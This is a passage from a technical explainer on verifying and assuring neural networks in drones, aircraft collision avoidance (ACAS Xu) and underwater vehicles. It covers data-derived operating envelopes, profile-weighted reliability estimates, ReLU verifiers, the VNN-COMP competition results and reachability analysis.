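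Even the full grid of 81 combinations has no tests between 10 and 50 m, and it omits any factor that nobody listed, such as silt that the vehicle's own thrusters stir up. Each combination is a fixed setting, so the grid also doesn't include a sudden change from clear to murky water during a run. One successful run per combination is weak evidence, because by the calculation behind the 3/*n* bound it rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent for that combination.

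### Deriving the envelope from data

Experts usually choose the factors and their limits early in development. They can easily write down a range for a single factor, but it is much harder to say how the factors depend on one another, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the envelope from recorded operating conditions instead.

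Their method, developed at the German Aerospace Center, places a bell-shaped curve on each recorded condition. The curve has a value of 1 at the recording and falls towards zero with distance. For any new condition, let *a*₁ to *a*ₙ be the heights of the *n* curves at that point. The method combines them into a single affinity between 0 and 1:

affinity = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) … (1 − *a*ₙ)

Suppose the drone team has recordings at 4 and 6 m/s, and each curve has a width (standard deviation) of 1 m/s. At 5 m/s, both curves have a height of 0.61, so the affinity is 1 − 0.39 × 0.39 = 0.85. At 8 m/s, the affinity is 0.14. If the team sets the threshold at 0.5, 5 m/s is inside the envelope and 8 m/s is outside.

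The curves have an advantage over a list of ranges when there are two or more factors. If a team has recordings of strong wind at noon and weak wind at sunset, separate ranges for wind and lighting would also include strong wind at sunset. The curves would give that combination a low affinity, because no recording is close to it in both wind and lighting.

To choose the threshold, the team sets aside some valid recordings and decides what share of them the envelope may wrongly exclude. The team can also supply conditions it knows are outside the envelope. If the affinity at one of these is too high, an algorithm repeatedly narrows the curve that contributes most until the affinity is low enough. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic benchmarks and an aviation case, and proved that under certain assumptions the derived envelope approaches the true one in volume as data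 accumulate.

For the drone trained only up to 5 m/s, such an envelope would end shortly above 5 m/s, and the mistaken approval up to 10 m/s would be easy to spot. The method shrinks the envelope to fit the data, which is sensible if the operator can accept a smaller envelope, but it does not show that the network works inside it. Christensen and colleagues merge near-identical recordings so that repeats do not affect the envelope's shape. One flight in a 9 m/s wind could therefore create a small approved region around 9 m/s, even if that flight was the network's only training example at that speed. The method also covers only the factors that the team recorded, so it would not detect a change in brightness if nobody logged brightness.

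### Checking every layout of a mission

For some questions, a computer can check all the cases at once, so sampling is unnecessary. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, a 2026 proposal from Bremen and Islamabad by Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, does this for the mission policy of a single drone. A mission policy is the set of rules that determines where the drone goes next and when it turns back or lands.

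One way to check a drone's policy is to describe its mission as a series of steps in a bounded three-dimensional space. The description covers the drone's motion, its battery, obstacles, no-fly zones, altitude limits and an emergency state from which the drone can no longer recover safely. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver then searches for a layout of the surroundings, and a flight path through it, that violate the mission's requirements. An SMT solver is a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and numerical conditions or proves that none exist. Any values it finds give the team a specific layout and flight path to examine. A proof that none exist means the policy meets its requirements in every layout within the stated bounds.

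A made-up case shows how this differs from trying examples. A drone turns back 1,800 m from home with 20 per cent of its battery left, and uses 1 per cent per 100 m, so it can fly another 2,000 m. A thin no-fly zone lies across its route and extends 300 m to either side. A tester places the zone halfway home, which makes the trip 1,897 m long, and the drone gets back. A solver that can place the zone anywhere along the route finds that putting it directly in front of the landing site makes the trip 2,125 m long, so the battery runs out. If the team assumes that zones extend at most 150 m to either side, the longest possible trip is 1,956 m, and the solver proves that the drone always gets home.

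The proof depends on those assumptions. A headwind that raises battery use by 5 per cent would invalidate it, because the drone could then fly only about 1,905 m. The method also checks the policy, not a neural network, and assumes that the drone moves as the model describes. A proof of the policy therefore does not show whether a learned controller will follow the planned path or whether a perception network will notice an obstacle.

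### Weighting by use

None of these measures takes account of how often each condition occurs. A team that searches for failures without an operational profile may spend its budget on ones that vehicles hardly ever meet, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021). A related paper, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), turns the profile into an estimate of how often a perception network will misclassify what it sees. It divides the network's input space into cells and computes

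chance of misclassification = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*e*ₘ

where *w* is the chance that the next input falls in a given cell, *e* is the network's error rate in that cell, and *m* is the number of cells.

Suppose an underwater vehicle's operating envelope has three cells. The vehicle spends 90 per cent of its time in clear water, where it misclassifies 0.1 per cent of objects; 9.9 per cent in murky water, where it misclassifies 2 per cent; and 0.1 per cent in clouds of silt, where it misclassifies half. Weighted by time, the error rate is 0.34 per cent. A plain average of the three rates would be 17 per cent, because it would treat silt as a third of the vehicle's operating time.

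The cells that Zhao and colleagues use are much smaller. They explain the method with points on a square, which stand for red and green traffic lights:

1. They divide the square into cells so small that each should contain only one colour. In the data, the smallest distance between a red and a green point is 0.004013, so they use cells 0.004 wide, which makes 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. They estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by smoothing the recorded points into a continuous density. This assumes that the recordings reflect actual use, although teams often collect training data in equal amounts for each category.
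3. They draw random points in each cell and count how many the network gets wrong. If a cell contains recorded points, their colour is the correct answer. If it contains none, the correct answer is whatever colour the network itself predicts most often there. If it contains both colours, they assume that the network is always wrong.
4. They add up the weighted error rates and calculate how uncertain the total is.

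At 0.04 seconds a cell, the whole calculation takes about 42 minutes. Zhao and colleagues ran it on this example and on two more sets of points:

| Data | Cells | Error on ordinary test set | Cells weighted equally | Cells weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-light example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

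Weighting by use raises the estimate each time, which suggests that the network makes more of its mistakes where inputs are common. More worryingly, the weighted estimates are well below the ordinary test error. If the test set reflects actual use, its error rate estimates the same quantity as the last column, yet the test error is nearly four times as high in the first example and almost ten times as high for the sparse data. The rule for empty cells is a likely cause. It uses the network's own majority vote as the correct answer, so if the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the wrong answer counts as correct. Sparse data leave more cells empty. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a strong assumption for a network that performs very poorly in some regions.

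Zhao and colleagues may have understated the uncertainty in the traffic-light example. Their estimate is 0.4891 per cent, with an upper bound of 0.4899 per cent at 97.5 per cent confidence. Their formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, so the variance they list, 0.000004, should give a bound of about 0.88 per cent. The published bound is right only if 0.000004 is actually the standard deviation.

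### From points to camera images

A point on a square is described by two numbers, while a camera image of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours takes 196,608. The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of values, so nobody could test every cell, and nearly all of them would contain no recorded image.

Zhao and colleagues compress each image into a few numbers that capture its main features, using a neural network called a variational autoencoder. They estimate the operational profile in this smaller space. They then turn points in the space back into images, define a small region of slightly altered images around each, and estimate the tested network's error rate in a random sample of these regions. Finally, they average the error rates, weighted by the profile. The result depends on the autoencoder keeping every feature that matters, but its reconstructed underwater images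 blur the background.

This method was tested on a simulated BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle, in a model of a wave tank. The YOLOv3 network had to recognise six objects: a pipe, a gas tank, a gas canister, an oil barrel, a floating ball and a docking cage. The training images came from a larger simulated pool, to keep training separate from the test. The autoencoder reduced each image from 196,608 numbers to eight.

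Zhao and colleagues compared a normally trained network with one that had undergone adversarial training, or training on images altered to cause mistakes. On ordinary test images, adversarial training reduced the network's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding and naming objects, from 0.92 to 0.85 overall and from 0.91 to 0.71 for the docking cage. But it also reduced the estimated chance of misclassification, because the network handled small alterations better. The different images were about equally common in the operational profile, so the experiment was a poor test of the weighting.

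On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, adversarial training nearly doubled the error on ordinary test photographs, from 8.5 to 16.3 per cent, but cut the estimated chance of misclassification from 31.5 to 9.7 per cent. The estimate depends heavily on the altered images. The method treats every alteration within a region as equally likely, so a network that is easily confused by pixel noise scores badly even if it handles real photographs well. Which network is safer depends on whether the vehicle's camera produces such noise. Real camera images contain glare, blur and murk, which change many pixels together.

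In a test on a physical ground robot that had to recognise five traffic signs, adversarial training cut the network's average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80. Zhao and colleagues concluded that a loss this large can make the network less reliable overall.

For the vehicle as a whole, the estimate covers only misclassification at the moment an object first comes into view. Zhao and colleagues exclude later frames because successive frames of the same object are not independent. They leave errors in locating the object, detecting it in time and tracking it to future work. A vehicle that correctly identifies a docking cage can still hit it if it misjudges the distance by a metre.

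Their error rates within regions also come from sampling. They examined four image regions closely and estimated the chance of an error in three of them at less than one in 10^18. They then ran ERAN, a program that tries to prove that a network makes no errors in a region, but it could not prove this for any of the four.

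## Proofs about a network on its own

ERAN proved nothing about the four image regions, but the network may still be correct there. Programs like ERAN, called verifiers, can fail to prove a true statement because their estimates are too rough. When a verifier succeeds, its proof covers every input in the region, because the verifier calculates with whole ranges of values instead of testing individual points.

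### A proof by hand

Suppose the drone has two wind sensors, with readings *a* and *b* that each lie between 0 and 10 m/s. A small network turns them into a lean angle in degrees:

```
h1 = max(0, a + b)
h2 = max(0, a - b)
angle = h1 + h2
```

The drone loses height if it leans more than 22 degrees, so the team wants to prove that it never does.

The simplest method is interval propagation, which carries the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the network. The sum *a* + *b* lies between 0 and 20, and so does h1. The difference *a* − *b* lies between −10 and 10, and the ReLU turns negative values into zero, so h2 lies between 0 and 10. The angle is therefore at most 20 + 10 = 30 degrees.

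That bound is correct but too loose. h1 reaches 20 only when *b* is 10, and h2 reaches 10 only when *b* is 0, so they can't reach these values together. Interval propagation ignores the fact that both neurons take input from the same sensor. A verifier that stopped here could not prove that the drone is safe, even though it is.

The remedy is to split the ReLU neuron h2 into two cases, one where it is active and passes its input on, and one where it is inactive and outputs zero.

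- If h2 is active, *a* is at least as large as *b*. The angle is (*a* + *b*) + (*a* − *b*) = 2*a*, which is at most 20.
- If h2 is inactive, *a* is no larger than *b*. The angle is *a* + *b*, which is also at most 20.

Every pair of readings falls under one of these cases, so the drone never leans more than 20 degrees. If the limit were 15 degrees, the active case would produce a counterexample, such as readings of 9 and 8, which give 18 degrees.

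### Why the cases multiply

The neuron h1 needed no split, because *a* + *b* is never negative. Each neuron that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases, so *n* such neurons can produce as many as 2^*n* cases. The PX4 network has 96 hidden neurons, so it could have about 8 × 10^28 cases.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and one is unlikely to be found. But many practical cases are much easier than the worst one, because in a small region of inputs most neurons stay active or stay inactive throughout, and only the rest need splitting into cases.

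Linear bounds reduce the number of splits further. Instead of a single highest value, the verifier keeps a straight-line formula that is never below the neuron's output. For a neuron whose input *z* ranges from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, the formula is

max(0, *z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)

For h2, *l* is −10 and *u* is 10, so h2 is at most (*a* − *b* + 10)/2. Adding h1 gives

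angle ≤ (*a* + *b*) + (*a* − *b* + 10)/2 = 1.5*a* + 0.5*b* + 5 ≤ 25

This is better than 30 because the formula still contains *b*, and part of it cancels. It would prove a limit of 25 degrees without any split, but not a limit of 22.

Branch-and-bound combines linear bounds with splitting. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole region. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits a neuron into its two cases, or halves the range of an input, and computes a new bound for each part. It then splits only the parts whose bounds are still too loose, so one good bound can remove the need to check millions of cases separately.

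### ACAS Xu and its 45 networks

Much of the research on verification has used the same example, an early prototype for ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a new family of airborne collision-avoidance systems. It tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees a second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees a second).

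ACAS Xu finds the advisory in a table that engineers computed in advance. The entry depends on the distance and direction of the intruder, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table takes up more than 2 GB, which is too much for existing avionics. Researchers therefore trained 45 networks to approximate it, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine ranges of time to loss of vertical separation. Together the networks take up about 3 MB. Each has five inputs, 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, and five outputs that score the advisories. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

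*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the compressed version performed as well as the table in simulation. But simulation only samples individual encounters, and a network can give a wrong advisory in an encounter that wasn't simulated. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to search for such advisories.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy linear conditions. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU function, and then adjusts one to fit the other. It splits a neuron into cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that once Reluplex had split about a tenth of the neurons, tighter bounds often settled the rest. They also tested five existing solvers on eight simple problems about the ACAS Xu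 networks, with a limit of four hours each. No existing solver solved more than three, while Reluplex solved all eight, each in under two minutes.

They then checked ten properties that describe sensible behaviour:

| Property | Checks | Proved | Refuted | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
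| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties, 42 networks each) | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Six properties of one network each | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The proofs took a long time. The 41 proofs in the top row took about 110 hours in total, and proving one of the single-network properties took 50 hours.

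The single refutation in the bottom row concerns aircraft that are well separated in height when the previous advisory was a weak left turn. The network should then repeat that advisory or report clear of conflict, but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither and its output also differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the developers could correct it by retraining.

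The 35 refutations in the second row are harder to interpret. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) describes 36 of the 45 networks as unsafe on the basis of the Reluplex results, and this one property accounts for nearly all of them. Yet Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so if that was a turn, they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away.

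That judgement is reasonable if only the winning advisory matters. But as Leino and colleagues explain, ACAS Xu does not know exactly where the intruder is, so it averages the scores over the possible positions. A very bad score for "clear of conflict" at one position could then make the average favour an unnecessary turn.

### Counting violations

A refutation provides one counterexample, which doesn't show whether the network fails at a single point or over half the region, so all 35 networks that failed the property look equally bad. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) propose instead calculating the violation rate, which is the share of inputs in the region that break the property.

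Their exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether any input in the region breaks the property, and then whether any input satisfies it. If the region contains both kinds of input, the method cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half. Eventually every part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and adding up the sizes of the unsafe parts gives the number of inputs that break the property. In a small example with two inputs, each rounded to two decimal places, 8,951 of the 10,201 possible inputs (87.7 per cent) broke the property.

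A violation rate lets a team choose the better of two imperfect networks, or check whether retraining has reduced a problem. Computing the rate takes far more work than finding a single counterexample, because the method calls the verifier again for every part. For larger networks, Marzari and colleagues offer a randomised method that gives a lower bound on the rate with a known level of confidence.

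To turn this rate into a probability of failure in use, the team still has to weight the unsafe parts by the operational profile. If the two-sensor drone had a limit of 15 degrees, about 28 per cent of all pairs of readings would break that limit, but this figure includes pairs such as 9 and 1 m/s, which two working sensors on the same small drone would hardly ever produce.

### How large a network can be

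Verifiers have improved a great deal since Reluplex, and an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has tracked them since 2020. The organisers give each tool a set of networks, properties and time limits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets.

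The competition's main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which runs linear bounds and branch-and-bound on a graphics processor, solved 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108. The ACAS Xu properties are now a standard set in the competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

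The largest network in the main track was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Its 18 problems allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. To reach its overall score, the winner must have solved at least one problem in every set, including this one, but the problem it solved here could have been one of the easiest.

The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. One set of problems in 2026 came from six much smaller image classifiers that researchers had trained to resist small changes to the pixels. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems overall, and on 14 per cent of the problems for the worst network. That network classified 85 per cent of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stays correct under small pixel changes for only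 60 per cent.

Researchers also shrink networks to make them verifiable. The object detector in the 2026 competition is a version of YOLOv2 with most of the network replaced by a much smaller one, and it takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. Controllers need this less because they are already small. The PX4 network has about 3,200 weights, compared with about 13,000 in a single ACAS Xu network. Its size is no obstacle to a proof, but its 15 inputs could still make a proof over the whole operating envelope slow.

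### Small changes to an image

For a controller, a team can describe the region a proof must cover in physical terms, such as all winds up to 10 m/s, but nobody can write down limits on pixel values that describe every image of a cyclist. For networks that take images, researchers usually prove local robustness instead, which means the network's answer stays the same for every image within a small distance of a given one.

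The distances are very small. One common choice is 1/255 of the brightness range, which is one step on the scale ordinary digital images use. A robustness proof at that distance covers every pattern of one-step changes, far more images than anyone could test. But it does not cover a visibly darker scene, like the one that made the DAVE-2 network steer into the guardrail. It also applies only to the images the team started from.

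One approach is to put an image generator in front of the network and verify the two together. A VNN-COMP benchmark does this with a network that generates a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance. The generator takes the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance as all five numbers vary within set ranges. Small changes in these numbers can alter many pixels together, as real changes in a scene do.

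This makes the property more realistic, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce. It does not cover lens flare, for example, if the generator never learned to produce it. In this case, the network that estimates the distance was also trained alongside the generator, so it is not one that a car would use on real camera images.

Another set of problems involves calculating what a camera would see as it moves through a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room. The pictures are realistic, but the movements are typically a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than a robot's camera moves through vibration alone.

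### Rounding and faulty verifiers

The proof for the two-sensor drone used exact arithmetic, but a flight computer rounds the result of almost every step. An ordinary 64-bit processor, for example, computes 0.1 + 0.2 as slightly more than 0.3. A network that never exceeds a limit in exact arithmetic can therefore exceed it slightly in flight.

Verifiers also round their calculations, because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Reluplex measured its accumulated error at regular intervals and restored its equations when the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

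A safety margin is enough to deal with rounding in most cases. The drone leans at most 20 degrees and its limit is 22, and rounding errors in three lines of arithmetic cannot add up to two degrees. A classifier has no natural margin because two answers can have almost equal scores, but a team can require the right answer to score higher than the others by a set amount. Some verifiers also allow for rounding in their bounds. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

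Borderline cases are awkward to score in the competition. The organisers rerun every claimed counterexample with one fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that found the counterexample gets its points, but the result does not count against another tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that the results in such cases can still differ on other hardware.

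Programming errors in the verifiers are probably a bigger danger than rounding. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The winner gave one and Vibecheck gave none.

A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. The organisers therefore include problems with known answers and networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. In the longer term, they want tools to write out each proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it.

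### Choosing what to prove

A verifier checks only the property it is given. The proof that the two-sensor network never commands a lean of more than 22 degrees is valid, but the drone still flies badly, because the network commands 10 degrees instead of the correct 5 when both sensors read 5 m/s.

Leino and colleagues note that many properties written by experts rule out a bad output without determining the right one. One ACAS Xu property forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, but a network could satisfy it with any of the four turns. The property applies when the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet a second or more. At that speed they are less than a second apart, so even the best turn would come too late if they were at the same height.

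The usual reply is that a property can be useful without being complete, because it rules out a specific hazard everywhere in its region. Ordinary tests can measure how accurate the network is otherwise. A team can also enforce a property that the network fails. Leino and colleagues add a final layer that checks the scores and reorders them when they break a property, which takes about 0.26 milliseconds for ACAS Xu. With this layer, all 36 unsafe networks satisfied the nine properties that it can express. Their accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, but the test treated the original networks' answers as correct, so it shows only that the layer did not change the winning advisories.

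Even so, people usually cannot list enough properties to describe everything a network should do. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, suggest writing a specification for the whole vehicle instead, which can be as simple as requiring that two aircraft never collide. None of the ten ACAS Xu properties guarantees this, because each concerns a single output of a network. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found collisions when the networks steered a simulated aircraft.

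## Proofs about the vehicle and its controller together

Whether an aircraft using ACAS Xu collides with another depends on a minute or more of advisories, each of which changes the aircraft's motion and therefore the network's next input. A proof that the aircraft stays safe has to cover the network and the aircraft together, from every possible starting state. Such proofs usually use reachability analysis.

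### Moving a whole set of states

The reachable set at a given time is the set of all states the vehicle could be in, starting from any state in a given set. A verifier computes it one control step at a time:

1. It takes a set of starting states, such as all positions within a metre of a hover point.
2. It bounds the commands that the network can give anywhere in that set, using the methods for checking a network on its own.
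3. It moves the whole set through the equations of motion under those commands.
4. It checks whether the new set touches any unsafe state, then repeats the process from step 2.

In a made-up example, a drone hovers 3 m from a wall. Its position *x* is its distance in metres from the hover point, positive towards the wall. Once a second, a small network sets its speed in metres per second:

```
h1 = max(0, x)
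h2 = max(0, -x)
speed = 0.5 * h2 - 0.5 * h1
```

The velocity is always −0.5*x*, so the drone halves its distance from the hover point every second. If it starts within 1 m, it is within 0.5 m after one second and within 0.25 m after two.

Interval propagation gives a much worse answer. The position lies between −1 and 1 and the speed between −0.5 and 0.5, so after one second the position lies between −1.5 and 1.5. To reach 1.5, a drone at 1 m would have to fly towards the wall at 0.5 m/s, but the network gives that command only at −1 m. The calculation has lost the link between position and command. The next step starts from the range that is already too wide, so the error grows:

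| Time | True range | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ±1 m | ±1 m |
| 1 second | ±0.5 m | ±1.5 m |
| 2 seconds | ±0.25 m | ±2.25 m |
| 3 seconds | ±0.125 m | ±3.4 m |

After three seconds, the computed range extends through the wall, while the real drone is at most 12.5 cm from its hover point. An over-approximation is a set that certainly contains the reachable set but may be larger. If it stays clear of the wall, so does the drone, but if it touches the wall, the result is inconclusive because the drone may never reach any of the overlapping states.

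Splitting the starting range reduces the error. If the verifier follows 20 pieces, each 10 cm wide, the false alarm comes in the eleventh second instead of the third. But a drone's full state usually has 12 numbers (position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate), and splitting the range of each into 20 pieces would make about 4 × 10^15 combinations.

A better remedy is for the verifier to track how the control command depends on the position. If it writes the new position as *x* − 0.5*x* and simplifies this to 0.5*x*, it gets the true range. For larger networks, it can carry forward linear bounds in terms of the starting state, much as it carries bounds from layer to layer within one network.

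The verifier can also work backwards from the wall. The drone can be 3 m or more from the hover point one second from now only if it is at least 6 m away now. The interval range after two seconds extends only to 2.25 m, so the drone can't hit the wall in the third second, even though the forward calculation alone could not rule this out.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran used a backward search on the ACAS Xu prototype, under conditions that favour the networks. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed. The ownship, the aircraft the networks steer, also keeps a constant speed, has perfect sensor data and follows each advisory immediately, turning at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees a second. Real encounters are harder, so a safe system should at least pass this test.

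Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, outside the system's operating range. An encounter counts as a collision if the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally when they have lost vertical separation, which is called a near mid-air collision in aviation.

Positions, speeds and headings vary continuously, so a computer cannot run the networks on every possible state. Bak and Tran rounded the state before passing it to a network, at first to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. This leaves a finite number of inputs, and a computer can run the networks on each one. The method does not need bounds on neurons, so it works for networks of any size or type that have few inputs.

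The search has four steps:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small groups by position, speeds and heading, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft were level or converging in height. With the first rounding, this makes 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier. At a known turn rate this calculation is exact.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and discard every state in which they would have given a different advisory.
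4. Repeat with the states that are left. If none are left, no encounter can end in that group. If some lie beyond 60,760 feet, an encounter that starts outside the system's range ends in a collision.

A collision found this way may occur only in the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replayed each one on the original networks without rounding. If it did not recur, they made the rounding finer and searched again. They proved that this process always ends, either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a collision in the original system.

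It ended quickly. The search usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four:

| What happens | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|
| The ownship turns as soon as the intruder is in range, but is too slow to get away | 140 | 1,113 |
| The intruder comes from behind, and the ownship turns into its path | 114 | 1,100 |
| The ownship keeps turning right in the last few seconds while the heights converge | 964 | 1,198 |
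| The advisory switches from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision | 111 | 390 |

The second case is the most troubling because the networks cause the collision. The ownship has already cleared the intruder's path when the networks command a right turn, and about 54 seconds later the aircraft are 254 feet apart. The published starting positions imply that the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if the ownship had flown straight.

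In the first three cases, the intruder flies at 1,100 feet per second, about the speed of sound, which would be very rare in civil airspace. The fourth involves ordinary speeds, about 120 km/h for the ownship and 430 km/h for the intruder. The problem there probably arises because the networks receive the direction to the intruder as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. The advisory changed exactly when the intruder passed directly behind the ownship, where the angle jumps from one end of that range to the other although the aircraft have hardly moved.

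### What simulation would have found

Bak and Tran then looked for the same collisions with random simulation. They ran a hundred batches with the aircraft at the same height and a hundred with the heights converging. Each batch had 1.5 million encounters, the number the networks' developers had used, under the same ideal conditions and with starting states spread evenly over the whole operating range.

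In level flight, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. With converging heights, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million. At that rate, about 93 per cent of batches contain no collisions, so a team that ran only one batch would probably miss the problem.

The simulated collisions were also less varied than those found by the backward search. Nearly all of those in level flight involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. Across 150 million simulations, none of them had an intruder slower than 928 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390. When the two aircraft were converging in height, the fastest ownship to collide in simulation flew at 343 feet per second, compared with 964 in the backward search.

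These rates do not show how often the prototype would fail in use, because real encounters are not spread evenly over all speeds and angles. The developers' simulations, which used a statistical model of real manoeuvres and included sensor noise, gave a probability of about one in 10,000 for a near mid-air collision, but they could not separate the effect of the noise from that of the networks. The developers also compared the number of collisions with and without the system. A system that prevents a hundred collisions and causes one does well on that measure, so the measure would not single out a case like the turn into the intruder's path.

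### What the proof covers

Since most of the collisions involved a slow ownship, Bak and Tran tried to prove that fast ones were safe. With finer rounding, they proved that the rounded system has no collisions when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second they found another collision, the third in the table, though it barely counted as one because the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart.

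The proven range covers less than a fifth of the speeds for which the networks were trained, and few unmanned aircraft fly near 1,000 feet per second. The proof is also for the rounded system, so an operator who wanted to rely on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. Bak and Tran suggest this as an option for certification. They expect the rounding to reduce performance slightly, but the resulting system would behave like a large lookup table.

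Another gap is that the analysis checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each get 2,400 feet closer between checks, and the forbidden circle is only 1,000 feet across, so the intruder could enter and leave it unnoticed. Because the proof covers every starting distance, a slightly different start would often put the intruder inside the circle during a check, but this is not guaranteed. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could close the gap by enlarging the sets. These gaps do not affect the collisions they found, which are real in the original model.

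Working backwards greatly reduces the computation this kind of proof needs. An earlier forward analysis of a simpler system with smaller networks took 227 hours of processor time for one pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. Bak and Tran proved the rounded ACAS Xu prototype safe at the same speeds in 61 seconds on 128 virtual processors, or about two hours of processor time.

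The problem is even harder without the ideal assumptions. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposed test problems with turning intruders, position errors of 100 feet, imprecise turns and delays of up to a quarter of a second. In simulations over the full range of speeds and directions, an intruder that turned steadily caused roughly 50 to 75 times as many collisions as one that flew straight. Sheikhi and Bak judged that the tools available in 2023 could not verify the original, unrounded system over its full range, even when the intruder flew straight.

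### An underwater vehicle and its obstacle

The ACAS Xu analysis could use simple equations because an idealized aircraft follows simple paths. An underwater vehicle's motion is more complicated, so engineers have to simplify their model of it before they can prove anything. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues at Vanderbilt University tried to prove in *Case Study* (2020) that a small vehicle inspecting a pipeline would not hit an obstacle in its path.

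The simulated vehicle's sonar supplies the distance to the obstacle and the closest distance at which the vehicle would pass it. A network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning, turns these two numbers into four. A normalisation formula converts the four into a change of heading and a speed, which a conventional controller carries out.

Reachability analysis of this whole chain was intractable, so Manzanas Lopez and colleagues kept the controller network and replaced almost everything around it. They used a second network in place of the sonar and a third in place of the normalisation formula. They modelled the vehicle and its conventional controller together with linear equations in eight state variables, fitted to manoeuvres recorded in the simulator.

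At each one-second step, they computed the exact set of outputs of all three networks. The number of separate pieces in the vehicle's reachable set grows quickly, so after each step they enclosed all the pieces in one box. This keeps the calculation manageable but adds some over-approximation. The vehicle had to stay more than 2 m from the centre of the obstacle, a box with 1 m edges.

| Starting distance | Starting course | Time covered | Result |
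|---|---|---|---|
| 24 m | Already passes about 8 m from the obstacle | 24 s | Proved |
| 49 m | Towards the middle of the obstacle | 30 s | Proved |
| 17 m | Towards the obstacle | 11 s | Inconclusive |
| 31 m | Small turn needed | 29 s | Proved, never closer than 12 m |

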